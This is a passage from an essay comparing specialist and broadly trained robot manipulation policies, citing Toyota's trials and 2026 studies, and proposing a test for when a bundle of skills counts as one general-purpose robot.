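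The best performer in Toyota's trials was itself a specialist, as the team calls it. The trials compared specialists that had broad training first with specialists that hadn't. The result is a good reason to start every skill from a shared model, but it doesn't show that one model should do all the jobs. Figure uses the approach that did best, with separate policies for toys, towels and beds, all fine-tuned from Helix 2.5.

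Later experiments have had similarly mixed results. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) trained ten specialists in simulation, each to handle one object with a robot hand, and then trained a single policy to handle all ten. The single policy succeeded 68.3% of the time, 26 percentage points below the specialists' average. The comparison favoured the specialists, because they had exact information from the simulator that a real robot wouldn't have. But their successful attempts helped train the single policy, and a policy that practised with all ten objects from the start succeeded only 56% of the time. π0.7 also used specialists this way, training on recordings of specialist models.

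In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) let copies of π0.5 practise picking up objects in simulated homes. A copy that practised one task did slightly better at it, on average, than a copy that practised many, but it often got worse with objects it hadn't practised with. With 144 tasks and the best training method, success with unpractised objects rose by up to 39 points. For one of the methods, training on 16 tasks together gave similar results to 16 separate runs, in about a third of the training steps.

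### Why broad training can win without AGI

Different jobs require many of the same abilities. A robot that sets a table and one that packs a box both must find an object, move the gripper to it, close with the right force and try again after a miss. If a new job needs ten such abilities and the model already has seven, the demonstrations have to cover only three, so the developer might need about 30% of the usual data. The real savings won't follow such a simple rule, but Toyota found a reduction of roughly this size.

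A robot also learns from varied data what to do when things go wrong. *Physical AI* describes a common method in which developers train a policy first on varied recordings, for robustness and recovery, and then on carefully chosen recordings of one task, for precision. A policy trained only on tidy demonstrations of one task may be unable to handle a cup lying on its side.

The model only needs to be good at handling objects to do all this. Toyota's model takes in camera images, the positions of the arms and an instruction, and outputs positions for two grippers over the next 1.6 seconds. It can't produce sentences, so it can't answer a question or plan a holiday. Its 532 tasks are varied for a robot at a table, but they are a tiny part of what people can do.

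Even within manipulation, broader training helps mostly with things similar to those in the training. In the experiment by Korniak and colleagues, the best method made the robot much better with forks and knives once its practice included spatulas, which need a similar grip. With wine bottles, the robot became much worse than it had been before any practice. Practising with one object in many rooms hardly helped with new objects. In a follow-up from Toyota, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues also say that gaps in the available robot data still limit how well these models generalise. An AGI should depend much less on whether its training included similar objects.

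### When a bundle counts as one robot

A standard needs a rule for bundles, or a company could put ten appliances in a van and call them a general-purpose robot. The rule shouldn't depend on how many models are inside, because an owner can't see that and a developer can change it with an update. A bundle of skills could count as one general-purpose robot if it meets four conditions:

- All the skills run on the body the customer bought, and nobody has to change the software between jobs.
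- The owner makes requests in ordinary words and never has to pick a skill.
- The tester includes jobs that need several skills and scores each job as a whole, so wet shirts in the drum are a failure.
- The robot can do a reasonable share of jobs for which nobody trained a skill.

The last condition separates a general-purpose robot from one that only has a long list of trained skills. To test this condition, the developer would freeze the system and give the tester a complete list of its trained skills. The tester would then draw jobs at random from a large inventory, discarding any that are on the list and any that a skilled teleoperator can't do with the robot's body.

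The remaining jobs fall into two groups, which the tester should score separately. Some only need existing skills in a new order, such as taking the used towels out of the bathroom and putting folded ones in their place. A system with a fixed set of skills could do these if it was good at selecting which skill to use next. Others need a new movement, such as threading a curtain onto a rail, and the system would fail nearly all of these however well it selected its skills.

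One demonstration and a night's practice would be a demanding but realistic limit on teaching for the new movements. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) finds that copying a single demonstration doesn't make a robot reliable, but that in many settings a broadly trained policy can become reliable by then practising on its own. If a person has to keep putting the curtain back on the floor during the night, that counts as help.

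A new skill should count towards the standard even if software in a data centre, rather than in the robot, learns it from the demonstration. In that case, the robot's maker has built a small version of Drexler's service for developing services. If the maker's engineers write the skill, the hours they spend should be counted as human help.

Half of the jobs that require new movements seems a reasonable pass mark, though any mark is somewhat arbitrary. With 50 such jobs, the robot would have to succeed at at least 32 for the tester to be 95% confident that it can do more than half of all jobs of that kind. A lower mark would still distinguish robots that can make new movements from robots that can only run the skills they came with, because the latter would score close to zero.

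Under this rule, the ten machines in the invented household are not a general-purpose robot, even if they do all the chores. Figure's three policies could meet the first condition if the robot switched between them by itself, but three chores are far too few. HomeBody takes requests in ordinary words and can combine its skills in new ways, but it would fail the jobs that require new movements unless it could also learn skills from demonstrations. A robot that passed could be very bad at accounting, so it wouldn't have to be an AGI.

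The rule doesn't matter for forecasts of paid housework, because ten appliances that together did 18 of a family's 20 hours of chores would put a cleaner out of work as surely as one robot that did the same chores.
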